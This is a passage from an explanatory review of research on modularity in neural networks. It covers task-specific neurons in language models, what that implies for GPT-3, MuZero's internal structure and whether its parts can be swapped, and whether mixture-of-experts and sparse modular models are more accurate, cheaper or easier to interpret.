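For comparison, in Han and colleagues' study, the top 1 per cent of neurons for each task overlapped by 9.8 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 4.7 per cent between tasks in different domains. Arithmetic in Italian and arithmetic in digits overlap less than two typical tasks in the same domain, although the two studies used different models. A domain such as "formal reasoning" may therefore contain many partly separate skills.

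The overlap also predicted accuracy. Models whose neurons for arithmetic in English overlapped more with their neurons for arithmetic in digits were more accurate in English. A given model was also more likely to answer a problem correctly when it made more use of the neurons for digits, and was almost always wrong when it made little use of them.

This matters for Han and colleagues' results because they discarded the problems their models got wrong. If those problems make less use of a domain's usual neurons, including them would have lowered the overlap between tasks in the same domain.

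*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a small group of neurons that helps with arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems alike. The three formats overlapped most in their highest-ranked neurons, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. Together with Han and colleagues' results, this suggests that arithmetic has a small core of neurons that several formats share, and other neurons that adapt it to each format.

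### What does this imply for GPT-3?

Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on GPT-3, because the company has never released the model's weights. Attribution patching needs the activation and gradient of every neuron, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Any conclusion about GPT-3 therefore has to come from tests on GPT-2, which has almost the same design, and on later models that are closer to GPT-3 in size.

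There is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 has specialised neurons for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found language units in GPT-2 Large and XL, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units for particular points of grammar in GPT-2 XL. Even the smallest GPT-2 partly separated language from other tasks, as did all six of Han and colleagues' larger models. GPT-3 lies between GPT-2 and these models in ability, so it would be surprising if it were an exception.

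It is less certain whether GPT-3 used different neurons for different kinds of reasoning, because that depends on which kinds it could do. The smallest GPT-2 failed nearly all of Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks and showed no clear separation between the neurons used for each, while the later models solved most of the tasks and showed a clear separation. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given examples, got every two-digit addition right but only about 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications. It may therefore have had specialised neurons for simple arithmetic, but it is harder to say whether it also used different neurons for physical and social reasoning.

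GPT-3 also differs from Han and colleagues' six later models in ways that could matter. It has more parameters than any of them and about twice as many feed-forward neurons as the largest, but OpenAI trained it on much less text. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to predict text, while the later models were also trained to follow instructions. Earlier work cited by Han and colleagues suggests that instruction training leaves a model's circuits largely intact, so this difference may matter least.

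Different abilities probably share parts in GPT-3 as well. GPT-2 Medium used most of the same attention heads for two quite different tasks, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model of the same design would differ. GPT-3 most likely has small groups of specialised neurons, while its attention heads and less important neurons serve many abilities.

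## What is known about modularity inside MuZero and similar agents?

MuZero is modular in a coarse sense by design, because it consists of three connected networks. It is unknown whether training also produced smaller modules inside those networks. Nobody appears to have divided MuZero's neurons into clusters, or removed groups of them to see which abilities it lost. The closest evidence comes from much smaller agents, which developed clear modules when researchers penalised their connections. Other experiments show how much MuZero's three networks depend on each other.

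### Three functions and one loss

Each of the networks computes one function.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Recent board positions or video frames | Hidden state |
| Dynamics | Hidden state and a possible move | Next hidden state and the points scored |
| Prediction | Hidden state | Policy and value |

The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value estimates how well the game will go. The hidden state is the set of numbers that the functions pass to each other. Schrittwieser and colleagues required it only to support good predictions, so it need not resemble the board or the screen.

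To choose a move, MuZero runs the representation function once on the current position. The search then explores possible continuations by repeatedly applying the dynamics function to the hidden state, and the prediction function evaluates each simulated position. In board games, the search runs 800 simulations per move.

MuZero's representation and dynamics functions for board games each have 16 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their result to their input. Each layer has 256 planes, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. Connecting one set of planes to the next with 3 × 3 filters takes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. With the usual two such layers per block, each function has about 19 million weights. The prediction function is much smaller. GPT-3 has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the three functions together.

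The training procedure ties the functions closely together. Take a chess position from a game that MuZero played against itself. The representation function, h, turns the position into a hidden state, s₀. The dynamics function, g, then receives the next five moves of that game, one at a time:

s₁ = g(s₀, a₁), s₂ = g(s₁, a₂), …, s₅ = g(s₄, a₅)

The network receives the later moves as input, but not the later positions. The prediction function computes a policy and a value from each of the six hidden states. Training compares each policy with the one the search produced at that point in the game, and each value with the final result. That makes 12 predictions, plus five predictions of the points scored in Atari games. All the errors and the L2 penalty are added into a single loss, and gradient descent adjusts all three functions at once. A bad prediction five moves ahead can therefore change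 the weights of the representation function. DeepMind halved the gradient each time it passed back through the dynamics function, so errors from later moves have less influence.

DeepMind deliberately trained MuZero's functions together. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that if an agent learns its representation, its model of the game and its planning separately, it can't adapt the representation or the model to planning.

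MuZero's functions also pass a large hidden state between them. It has as many planes as the layers inside each function, which in Go comes to 19 × 19 × 256 = 92,416 numbers. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, two halves of a network specialised strongly only when very few of the connections between them remained. MuZero's design has no such bottleneck, so it does little to force its functions to specialise.

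### Can the functions work without each other?

Removing MuZero's dynamics function during play does little harm in Atari games but a lot in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the trained program to one simulation per move in Atari, so it just followed the policy for the current screen. It still played well, and more search improved its scores only slightly, up to about 100 simulations. In Go, search made a much larger difference. But the policy had been trained on search results, so the dynamics function had already contributed to it.

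The opposite test withholds new observations, so the agent must rely on its dynamics function. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues ran this test in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), using tiny versions of MuZero trained on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each function was a two-layer network with 32 hidden neurons, and the hidden state had only four or eight numbers. The agents still solved the task when they saw the car's true position and speed only once every ten steps, although they had been trained to predict only three steps ahead. This result comes from a single run of each version.

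The same experiments also showed that the functions do not share one consistent code. De Vries and colleagues computed the hidden states for a successful run of the car in two ways. They first used the representation function to encode every observation, and then used it to encode only the first observation, with the dynamics function computing the later hidden states from the car's actions. The two series should describe the same run, but they ended up in completely different regions of the space of hidden states. This happened repeatedly in different experiments.

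The loss depends on the policy, value and reward predicted from each hidden state, but not on how closely s₁ matches the hidden state that the representation function would give for the actual next position. The two can therefore differ, as long as the prediction function gives accurate outputs for both. When de Vries and colleagues added a penalty for the mismatch, the agents learned MountainCar faster, but the penalty did not help in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

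The functions may also do work outside their nominal roles. In Go, MuZero played slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero knew the rules and used 20 residual blocks to evaluate each position, compared with MuZero's 16. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may refine MuZero's analysis of the position as well as update the board. If so, the dynamics function does part of the evaluation, and the labels in the table above describe each function's inputs and outputs better than its internal computation.

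The dynamics function also depends on the policy to keep the search close to the kind of play it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate when it evaluates ways of playing that differ from those in its training data. The policy partly compensates by directing the search towards moves that MuZero would normally consider. A dynamics function that works well with its own policy might therefore do worse with another.

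### Could one part be swapped for its counterpart from another training run?

Replacing a module in MuZero with one from another training run would almost certainly fail without some form of translation, although an engineer would expect modules that do the same job to be interchangeable. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers. One run might store the lead in material in the first number and the danger to the king in the second, while another run did the reverse. Both programs could play equally well, but a prediction function from one would make wrong predictions from the hidden states of the other. The real hidden state has 256 planes, and reordering them, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the loss exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect two runs to settle on the same order.

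*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether parts of separately trained agents can be interchanged. The agents, which are simpler than MuZero and do not plan ahead, learned to drive a car around a track using only images of it. The researchers cut each network in two after its convolutional layers, giving an encoder that processes the image and a controller that chooses the action, then joined encoders to controllers from other training runs. Even when the runs differed only in their random starting point, the average score fell from 829 to 175. Nobody appears to have tried this with MuZero.

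In a follow-up, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) added a translation step between the two parts. They showed matching images to both encoders and calculated the linear transformation that best turned one encoder's output into the other's. Neither part needed further training. They also ran tests on LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft.

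| Game | Original agents | Parts swapped | Parts swapped, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 829 | 175 | 822 |
| LunarLander | 221 | −413 | 19 |

In CarRacing, the translated agents drove about as well as the originals, so the two encoders had evidently learned much the same information but arranged it differently. Translation also made it possible to combine an encoder trained on a green background with a controller trained to drive slowly. In LunarLander, translation recovered only part of the lost performance. The researchers suspect that small translation errors are enough to make the spacecraft crash.

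MuZero would be harder to translate than either of these agents. A translation based on encoded observations might not suit the hidden states that the dynamics function produces, since de Vries and colleagues found the two kinds of state in different regions. Exchanging the representation function might work better because it runs only once per move, but later hidden states would still depend on how the dynamics function handled the translated state. These are inferences from MuZero's design, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

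Researchers have reused parts of MuZero as a starting point for more training, which is a much easier test because the other parts can adapt. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports that starting from a trained representation or dynamics function helped MuZero learn new tasks only a little. The agent still had to find out what earned rewards in each new task, which may have been the main difficulty. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), researchers took an agent without a learned model and moved its image encoder and the layers that propose actions into a variant of MuZero. The dynamics function had to be trained from scratch because the other agent had no equivalent.

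### What does the hidden state contain?

MuZero's hidden state seems to capture much of the real situation, even though nothing requires it to. In MountainCar, de Vries and colleagues could largely recover the car's position and speed from it. The hidden states for two situations were also far apart when the car could not get directly from one to the other, even if the positions and speeds were similar.

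In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied larger games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained their own MuZero models with two or three residual blocks and added a decoder, a network trained to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. For familiar board positions, the decoder placed the stones accurately. In Atari games, it reproduced the general outlines but often lost small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout.

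The pictures became blurrier with each step the dynamics function predicted. In Atari games they were much worse beyond five steps, the number MuZero is trained to predict. The search could often make up for these errors because it averages values over many imagined positions. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. The Go and Gomoku models kept improving with more simulations, while those for Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse after several thousand.

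Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so it also changed the hidden states it was meant to measure. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong unless the decoder's errors had a high weight in the loss, but models trained with a lower weight scored about the same or slightly better. So MuZero can play Breakout well with a hidden state that a decoder can't turn back into the screen, and the clearer pictures are partly due to the extra training.

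Researchers have found recognisable concepts and plans in related agents too. In 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that simple linear formulas could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess network, represents moves it predicts for later in the game. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, forms internal plans, and that changing those plans changes what it does.

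AlphaZero's network has almost the same design as MuZero's, so MuZero probably represents similar concepts. But finding these concepts in a network doesn't show that each has its own module, because the same neurons can represent material, king safety and a planned move as different patterns of activity. To show that two concepts belong to separate modules, researchers would need a double dissociation.

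### Modules in the policies of small agents

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) is the closest to a study of this kind for reinforcement learning agents. Its agents moved around small grids in three tasks: reaching a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles, doing the same in three dimensions, and going to the correct one of two keys. The agents received the coordinates of each object, and their policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

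The researchers gave each neuron a position and penalised connections according to their length and strength. Leaving out some constants, the penalty for each connection was

log(length × strength + 1).

This penalty favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. At a length of 1, one connection of strength 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while ten connections of strength 0.1 add 0.95. An L2 penalty like MuZero's does the opposite. Soligo and colleagues also let neurons swap positions during training to shorten important connections, and later removed the weakest weights.

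With a strong enough penalty, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. One module used horizontal coordinates to choose between left and right, and another used vertical coordinates to choose between up and down. In the obstacle tasks, the strongest penalties separated the modules completely. In the key task, the modules still shared one input, which told the agent which key to find.

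To test the modules, the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. In one network for the key task, disabling the vertical module reduced vertical moves by 95 per cent. In a network with a weaker penalty, the reduction was 91 per cent, but disabling the horizontal module reduced horizontal moves by only 42 per cent. In the obstacle tasks, the agents succeeded less often with a module disabled, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules could evidently still make sensible decisions. This is good evidence of functional as well as structural modularity, although setting every parameter to the same extreme value is a crude way to disable a module.

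These modules came from a modularity technique, so they are not emergent in the sense that matters for MuZero. The networks that Soligo and colleagues trained without any penalty are more relevant. Their modules were much less isolated than those of every penalised version, meaning that a much smaller share of the modules' connection weight stayed inside them. The researchers did not test a plain L2 penalty. They also did not compare the unpenalised networks with shuffled copies, as Filan and colleagues did for image networks, so the unpenalised networks may still have been slightly more modular than chance.

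Modularity reduced performance in some of the tasks. At the point where modules appeared, the agents' average success rate was about 12 per cent lower in the two obstacle tasks, but less than 1 per cent lower in the key task.

The number of modules also depended on the task. When Soligo and colleagues applied their method to Pong, the network formed a single module despite a penalty designed to divide it into modules. Pong's paddle moves only up and down, so the task has no separate parts. Chess and Go have far more structure than Pong, but it is less obvious how to divide them, because the best move in one area often depends on the rest of the board.

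### One game or many

Training a separate network for each game probably put less pressure toward modularity on MuZero than GPT-3's training put on GPT-3. According to the interference argument, networks separate tasks when the same neurons would have to respond to similar inputs in conflicting ways. GPT-3 often has to continue the same words differently in different texts, whereas a chess position has the same good moves every time. Openings and endgames need different knowledge, but they also look different, and much of what a network learns about how pieces move and capture applies to both.

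MuZero also has separate weights for interpreting a real position and for predicting the next one, so training doesn't have to separate these tasks. In a single network, they might compete for neurons.

If this reasoning is right, interference should become a bigger problem when one network learns many games. Later versions of MuZero give mixed evidence. *UniZero* (2024) replaced MuZero's dynamics function with a transformer and trained one model on eight Atari games. The model's average score about matched that of separate models for each game, so sharing did little overall harm. It also did considerably better than a MuZero trained on all eight games. The researchers evidently considered interference a possible problem, because in early experiments they tried several methods for handling conflicts between the games' gradients, such as PCGrad, which removes the part of one task's gradient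 that works against another's.

UniZero's successor, ScaleZero, has modules built in. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes replacing the standard transformer blocks with mixture-of-experts blocks, which let different inputs use different sub-networks. ScaleZero's designers did this to reduce interference between tasks. They also changed the image encoder and the way the model normalises its hidden state, so comparing the complete UniZero and ScaleZero systems can't show how much the experts helped.

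A direct test on MuZero would be feasible, at least for Atari. DeepMind published pseudocode and results with its paper but no trained networks, so researchers would have to train their own. For each board game, DeepMind used 16 of Google's specialised TPU chips for training and 1,000 to generate games. Each Atari game needed 8 chips for training and 32 for play, and took about 12 hours. Researchers could train an Atari network with and without the L2 penalty, compare its n-cut with that of shuffled copies, and disable each cluster to see whether MuZero can no longer predict points, judge positions or choose moves.

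## Do models trained to be modular perform better?

Training a model to be modular has mostly not made it more accurate. It can let the model run on a single subject with less computing power and make it easier to understand, though the models that are easiest to understand need far more computing power. There is some evidence that modularity helps a model generalise, but not enough to support the LessWrong post's claim that modularity causes generalisation.

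### How a mixture of experts works

Much of this evidence comes from mixtures of experts. In these models, the sub-networks, or experts, replace the usual feed-forward layer, and a small network called the router chooses which of them process each token. It works in four steps:

1. The router gives every expert a score for the token.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It selects the few experts with the highest probabilities.
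4. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose there are four experts, A to D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The usual conversion (softmax) gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If two experts are active at a time, the layer's output is

0.64 × A's output + 0.24 × B's output.

C and D do nothing for this token, but the next token may use them.

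A router can easily end up sending nearly everything to a few experts, so developers add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

penalty = number of experts × sum over experts of (share of tokens received × average probability)

With four experts and one active at a time, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 if the router uses all four equally. It is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 if the router sends every token to one expert with a probability of 1.

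Neither this penalty nor the ordinary loss rewards an expert for specialising in a subject. Load balancing can even discourage such specialisation, because developers often calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which encourages the router to spread each document's tokens over many experts.

### Do separate experts have separate abilities?

In a standard mixture of experts, the experts often specialise in types of word instead of subjects. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained such a model and grouped tokens by the experts its router favoured for them. The groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of this work, gives the example of a health article whose largest group of tokens was "Possessives & Definite Articles". The model therefore processed those tokens much like the same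 words in any other text.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether experts have separate abilities by removing them from Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts, 8 of which are active for each token. For each of six subjects, they chose the 16 experts that the router favoured most for that subject compared with the other subjects. They fixed their predictions before removing any experts. The table shows how much the model's loss per token rose.

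| Experts removed | Rise on own subject | Upper range for 16 random experts | Largest rise on a related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general knowledge) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

A rise of 1.80 means that the model gave the correct next token about a sixth of its previous probability. Five of the six groups clearly mattered for their own subject. But Salomone and colleagues counted a group as a module only if the damage to other subjects was at most a third of the damage to its own, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, and only the Arabic experts met that criterion.

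Removing the maths experts had little effect on loss on general knowledge, but it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on maths problems and 11 on general questions. The accuracy tests were small, with 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easier to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths and general reasoning share computations.

Specialisation may be easier to see in neurons than in whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to each layer's output on texts about medicine, code and other subjects. The top 6.25 per cent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent between two samples of the same kind of text, and by 15 to 24 per cent between samples of different kinds.

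These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other subjects. For each kind of text, between 13 and 23 per cent of the experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons that ranked highly for that kind alone. The router also sent those experts a larger share of the tokens from that kind of text. An expert can therefore specialise partly in medicine while still processing other subjects, which helps explain why some researchers find experts that specialise in subjects and others don't.

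### Giving each document its own experts

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to make experts specialise in subjects without anyone assigning the subjects. Because a document is usually about one subject, they required all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same pool during training. Other documents can use other pools.

The router itself selects the pool by averaging its probabilities over all the tokens in the document and keeping the experts with the highest averages. Suppose experts A, C and D form the pool in the earlier example. B, the token's second-ranked expert, is no longer available, so the router rescales the other three probabilities to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the token uses A and C instead of A and B.

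Two other changes made this work. Wang and colleagues calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, so that different documents had to use different experts but the tokens within one document didn't. They also varied the pool size at random. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts was tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. It scored 36.6 per cent when it used 32 experts and 33.6 per cent when it used all 128.

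The paper calls the result "emergent modularity" because the subjects come from the data. But the shared pool is a modularity technique, so EMO is not evidence about ordinary training.

### Are modular models more accurate?

EMO is a good test because Wang and colleagues also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text. Both models have 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, with about 1 billion parameters and 8 experts active for each token. The main training run used a trillion tokens.

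| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of the five rows, though Wang and colleagues are roughly right that the two match. EMO also scored lower on the same four rows in a shorter training run on 130 billion tokens. These small differences give no sign that modularity made the model more capable.

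Having experts does improve performance. In the shorter run, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters scored 33.0 per cent on MMLU, compared with 37.5 for the standard mixture and 38.1 for EMO. The standard mixture achieved nearly all of this gain without experts that specialised in subjects, so the gain comes from the architecture and not from separate abilities. A mixture of experts can store far more than an ordinary model that does about the same amount of computation per token.

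AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned the experts' roles in advance. They started from existing language models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. The four experts were for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, after four networks in the human brain. Training had three stages:

1. They trained each expert on its share of 3,055 worked examples, in which GPT-4o had labelled every sentence with the expert that should handle it.
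2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 general instructions and answers, without telling it which expert to use.

The router kept the roles from the first two stages throughout the third. For comparison, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a model with four experts but no assigned roles on the same data. The next table gives the average score on eight tests for models based on Meta's Llama 3.2.

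| Model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5 | 53.4 |
| Four experts, no assigned roles | 38.8 | 51.1 |
| Four experts with roles | 40.1 | 52.2 |

Assigning roles made the experts more useful, but the ordinary model still did better on average than the expert models with or without roles. It beat the model with roles on seven of the eight tests at each size, though many of these differences are within the margin of error. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the 1-billion-parameter model with roles averaged 26.8 per cent on four tests, against 25.4 for the ordinary one. The paper's claim that the design matches or outperforms comparable models is fair for some versions, but specialisation did not reliably improve accuracy.

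The losses that Filan's and Golechha's teams used to create clusters also mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

### Are modular models cheaper to run?

EMO can run in much less memory when it has to handle only one subject. A standard mixture of experts has to keep all its experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few, because the next token may use any of the others. If one subject depends on a small set of experts, a user can load only that set.

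Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking the experts on a few example questions from each subject and keeping only the top ones. When EMO kept 32 of its 128 experts, its accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell by about 1 percentage point, while the standard model's fell by about 10. With 16 experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. A single test question with a few solved examples was enough to choose suitable experts for EMO.

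With only 8 experts, EMO correctly answered a maths problem about how much longer Harry slept than James, while the standard model mostly repeated the number 2005. This example makes EMO look somewhat better than it is, because with 8 experts it solved only 6.9 per cent of GSM8K problems.

With 16 experts, EMO needs roughly 2 billion of its 14 billion parameters in memory, but it doesn't do much less computation because each token still uses 8 experts. The method also works only for a fairly specific subject. On questions in MMLU's "other" category, small sets of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages, which is reasonable for a test of specialised use. A general assistant would still need the full model.

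Developers can partly add this kind of modularity late in training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after a trillion tokens of training and applied the shared pools only during the last 50 billion. The table compares the resulting model's MMLU scores with those of EMO, which had shared pools from the start.

| Experts kept | Shared pools from the start | Shared pools only at the end |
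|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |

Modules might also reduce the compute needed to update a model. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues note in *Train separately, merge together* (2026) that training a finished model on new data can make it lose abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues trained 32 of EMO's experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the 32 experts did by themselves.

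Developers can also save memory in standard mixtures by removing individual neurons instead of whole experts. Zhou and colleagues kept the neurons that mattered most across several subjects. With three quarters of their neurons, six models retained 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance on average. Removing half the neurons reduced memory use by 36 to 43 per cent. Developers can remove far more of EMO, but only if they give up its performance on other subjects.

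### Are modular models easier to understand?

The clearest benefit of modular training so far is that it makes models easier to understand. EMO's experts form groups with recognisable subjects, such as health, news reporting and US politics, so a developer can see roughly which part of the model is handling a text. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, but they did not test this.

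AlKhamissi and colleagues tested what their experts do by removing them. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on maths, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert greatly reduced performance on most tests. The experts' roles were less distinct on a varied set of reasoning problems, where several experts contributed.

The experts didn't always learn their roles. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward layers, as in a normal mixture of experts, the same training produced specialised experts in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but not in the 3-billion-parameter one. The full design produced specialised experts at both sizes, but the researchers did not test it on larger models.

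In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code, removing connections instead of adding experts. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. This limited the number of connections, much as the connection cost did in Clune and colleagues' evolution experiments.

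Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. For example, Python accepts either single or double quotation marks around a piece of text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this has only nine connections:

- One neuron detects an opening quotation mark.
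- Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which are much harder to interpret.

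*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that many of the remaining weights have an understandable role even on their own.

But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model, but they suggest building a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level to learn what to look for in ordinary ones.

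Sparse models may already help with this in another way. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with a way to translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one.

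### Does modularity cause generalisation?

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* supports its claim that modularity causes generalisation mainly with evolution experiments in which "more modular networks are more adaptable". Those networks needed fewer generations of selection to learn a changed goal. In machine learning, however, generalisation usually means doing well on new examples without further training. A network could adapt quickly to a new goal without generalising well in this sense, or the reverse.

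*Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of modular designs, similarly argues that deliberately built modules help models transfer what they have learned and combine it in new ways, partly because a developer can update one module without changing the rest.

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether the neuron groups in ordinary models are useful in this way. They grouped neurons with similar input weights in one or two of a model's later feed-forward layers, usually into 64 groups. During fine-tuning, each token used only the quarter or half of the groups whose average input weights best matched it. The method added no parameters. In most of the experiments below, they trained only a small set of extra weights in the attention layers and left the neurons unchanged.

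| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With neuron groups |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, eight language tasks | 84.35 | 85.09 |
| GPT-2 XL, eight language tasks | 84.61 | 85.45 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), MMLU | 46.96 | 47.58 |
| Llama (30 billion parameters), MMLU | 56.18 | 57.11 |
| T5-Base, six tasks learned together | 65.73 | 73.29 |
| T5-Base, data from other sources | 51.65 | 53.20 |

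Most of the gains are below one point. The T5 gain on six tasks learned together is much larger, as expected from the interference argument, but the score was only 67.98 with 8 groups instead of 32. Qiu and colleagues could also choose between several group settings that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have, so some of the smaller gains may come from choosing the best one.

The choice of groups mattered, since fine-tuning BERT-Large with random groups worked slightly worse than the ordinary method. When Qiu and colleagues merged the groups back into normal layers after training, nearly all of the improvement remained, while dividing a model only after ordinary fine-tuning did not help on average. Modularity can therefore improve training even if the finished model runs as a single network. They suggest that the groups block neurons that would otherwise interfere with learning. However, applying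 the method to every second layer of GPT-2 XL made the results slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Later work supports the forum claim less strongly. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained their model on medical text and report better results on questions unlike its training data, but the average over four medical tests rose by only 0.3 points. EMO is a more direct test because it differs from its standard counterpart only in how it was trained to use its experts. Its experts are far more separable, yet it does no better on questions it hasn't seen. The shared pools might hurt performance enough to hide a small benefit from modularity, but EMO should have had a clear advantage if modularity were the main cause of generalisation.

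The post also argues in the other direction, that selecting for generalisation selects for modularity because modularity causes generalisation. That wouldn't follow even if modularity did help, because a network may generalise in other ways. In the EMO experiment, the standard model did at least as well as EMO on most tests, even though its experts were of little use in small groups.
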